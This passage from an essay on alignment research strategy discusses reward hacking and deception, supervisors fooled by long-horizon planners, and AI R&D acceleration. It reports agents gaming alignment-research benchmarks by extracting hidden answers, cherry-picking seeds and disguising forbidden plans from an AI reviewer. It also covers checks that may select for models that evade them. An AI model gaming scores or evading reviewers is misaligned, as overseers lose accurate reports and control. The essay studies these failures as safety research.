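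Another reply is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025). They aren't neutral, since they write that critics think their own work will destroy the world. But the theory is hard to test, as their title suggests. If the worst problems stay hidden until the critical try, good results from weaker systems can't count for much against it. The theory could still be true, and a developer who ignored it because it is hard to test would be taking a large risk.

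In his discussion with Alfour, Christiano was more optimistic about early evidence. He thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score without doing what its developers want, before it became catastrophic. He gave a better than even chance that they could do the same for deception, if deception turned out to be a problem. They could also test the ability that a safety method relies on. If a method requires understanding a model's internal calculations, for example, they can try it on today's models. Researchers should then prefer methods that have no special reason to fail just when failure becomes catastrophic.

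Alfour expected such tests to become unreliable once systems acted in the real world. For example, a model might begin to store information in notes on the Internet, where tools that examine only its internal numbers would miss it. Christiano asked why this should happen at the same time as the catastrophe. If models often change how they store information, researchers can study many such changes beforehand, and if they change only once, Alfour needs to explain when and why.

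They disagreed in the same way about supervision. Alfour imagined a supervisor, made up of people and AI assistants, that can judge plans up to a day ahead. The AI it supervises then learns to plan years ahead and proposes a disastrous plan, which the supervisor approves. Christiano replied that this leaves out the important step, which is how the planner gets ahead of the assistants. He argued that developers can train both on the same data, so whatever teaches one to plan further ahead should also help the other. Alfour suggested that the planner would learn new skills by acting in the world, but never explained to Christiano's satisfaction why the assistants couldn't benefit as well.

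Christiano made the stronger case in this exchange, because he could name experiments and Alfour mostly could not. But Christiano conceded that deception might never appear in the laboratory, and that people might see a clear warning and delay for only a year or two. His argument shows that developers can learn a great deal before the critical try, which Yudkowsky also believes, but it doesn't show that they will learn enough.

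Having only one irreversible try strengthens the case for hardening a system before anyone depends on it. It gives less guidance on what to research first, because an approach must be both workable and hard to defeat by the time it is tried.

### Less time than cryptographers had

The evaluation organisation METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

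The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

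Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two if the rate of progress really has doubled. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power, but METR doesn't think this explains the acceleration, so the methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays the same, doubling the rate of improvement takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that today's rate takes ten times as much work. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in its investigation.

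None of this would matter much if alignment research were speeding up equally. Two experiments in 2026 tested whether AI agents can do it.

### Agents that do alignment research

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. This resembles the problem people will face if they have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. The weak model labels some examples, and the agents look for ways to train the strong model well in spite of the errors in those labels. Their score is the share of the performance gap they recover:

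(result − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − weak model's accuracy)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with true labels. A method that gets the strong model to 65% scores 0.25.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Import AI (2026) reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. But when Wen and colleagues tried another of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspected that they had not drawn out the larger model's knowledge properly.

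The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct.
- On coding, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they needed neither model's judgement.
- They trained the same model repeatedly with different random numbers and kept the luckiest result.
- They changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the hidden answers.

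The last trick resembles Bleichenbacher's attack on SSL, which extracted one bit from each server reply. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner designed their experiment to be harder to cheat. They chose ten problems, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods and trying them on a small model. The agents never saw the test questions. Each method's score was a geometric mean across several tests, so a method that halved failures on two tests but achieved nothing on a third scored zero.

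The best methods improved results on a hidden test for all ten problems, and also worked on larger models. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea every time. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after a trial and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. The methods may also have made the models worse at following instructions, but the experiment was too small to confirm this. Scores fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them, and the test could reliably detect only drops of about that size or more.

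Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent ran the same method again, hoping for a better score. Others copied the format of a test into their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the AI that reviewed it. None of the methods that the researchers reported as the best came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score might be.

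In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This suggests that agents can already do useful work on a large model, at least when another program can grade the result.

### Which work gets faster

Claude found the attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, so automation could speed up both the search for ideas and the hardening. But in both kinds of work, only some results are easy to check.

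| Work | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Finding workable ideas | A training method raises a test score | The score measures what people care about |
| Hardening | An attack succeeds | No serious attack remains |

People can confirm a flaw that an AI points out, but when it reports none, they can't easily tell whether it missed one. For this reason, Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty in alignment research to move from inventing and testing methods to designing good measures. Chen and colleagues add that some dangerous failures may be too new or rare to have a test, and others may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days. They fear alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability.

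The slower work could limit how much AI speeds up a research programme. Suppose a programme would take people ten years, and half of that time goes to work whose results are easy to check. If AI makes that half ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the programme takes five and a half years. That is 1.8 times as fast, slightly less than METR's estimate for the improvement of Anthropic's models.

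The other half may change. Companies want AI systems that are good at science in general, which includes noticing when an experiment doesn't measure what it is supposed to, and alignment researchers could use that skill too. But a company that misjudges a new capability will usually find out when customers or benchmarks show that the model is worse, and can try again. Wrongly judging a powerful model to be safe may not lead to such a clear correction.

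### Many checks instead of a theory

Sam Bowman of Anthropic proposed a way to manage without a full theory of alignment in *Putting up Bumpers* (2025). He doubts that researchers will understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a given training method will succeed. But he thinks that current methods could work on the first AI systems to match human experts, and that developers could probably detect a failure before it did irreparable harm.

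Developers would train a model by the usual methods and look for misalignment in several largely independent ways, such as examining its internal calculations and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they found a warning sign, they would look for its cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. They would keep monitoring the model after release. Anthropic did something like this with Claude 3.7. It tested partly trained versions, found reward hacking on coding tasks, and partly corrected it by changing the training.

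Bowman recognises that repeating this process can select for a model that evades the checks. This risk depends on how many checks there are, how different they are, and how often training goes wrong. Suppose nine out of ten attempts produce a misaligned model, each check misses 30% of misaligned models, and aligned models always pass. The table shows the probability that a model that passes every check is misaligned.

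| Checks | Chance that a passing model is misaligned |
|---|---|
| Two independent checks | 45% |
| Six independent checks | Less than 1% |
| Six checks that all miss the same models | 73% |

The proposal therefore depends on the checks failing in different ways. To harden the checks, Bowman wants red teams, researchers who know every check, to build deliberately misaligned models and try to get those models past all the checks. If the red teams failed, that would be only limited evidence of safety, as with the Air Force's tiger teams. Bowman expects the approach to become unreliable for systems that are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety. He hopes that by then developers will have trustworthy AI researchers to help them find something better.

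### Whether it is time to change emphasis

The Arbital respondent planned to move towards the security mindset once researchers began to understand which approaches could work. Researchers have reached that point for models like those that companies now sell. Training on human feedback is practical, researchers can measure many of its failures, and AI agents can reduce some of them within days. Attackers have plenty to work on, so researchers no longer have to wait for a better basic idea before hardening these methods.

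Researchers do not yet have a workable idea for aligning systems far more capable than people. Christiano's low odds for every current approach reflect this, and the proofs about debate rely on assumptions that nobody has established for such systems. Researchers could attack today's methods until they stopped finding flaws and still have nothing that would work on such systems. Some researchers should therefore keep looking for new approaches.

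The respondent's condition isn't tied to what companies build in the meantime, and faster progress also makes this weakness more serious. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.
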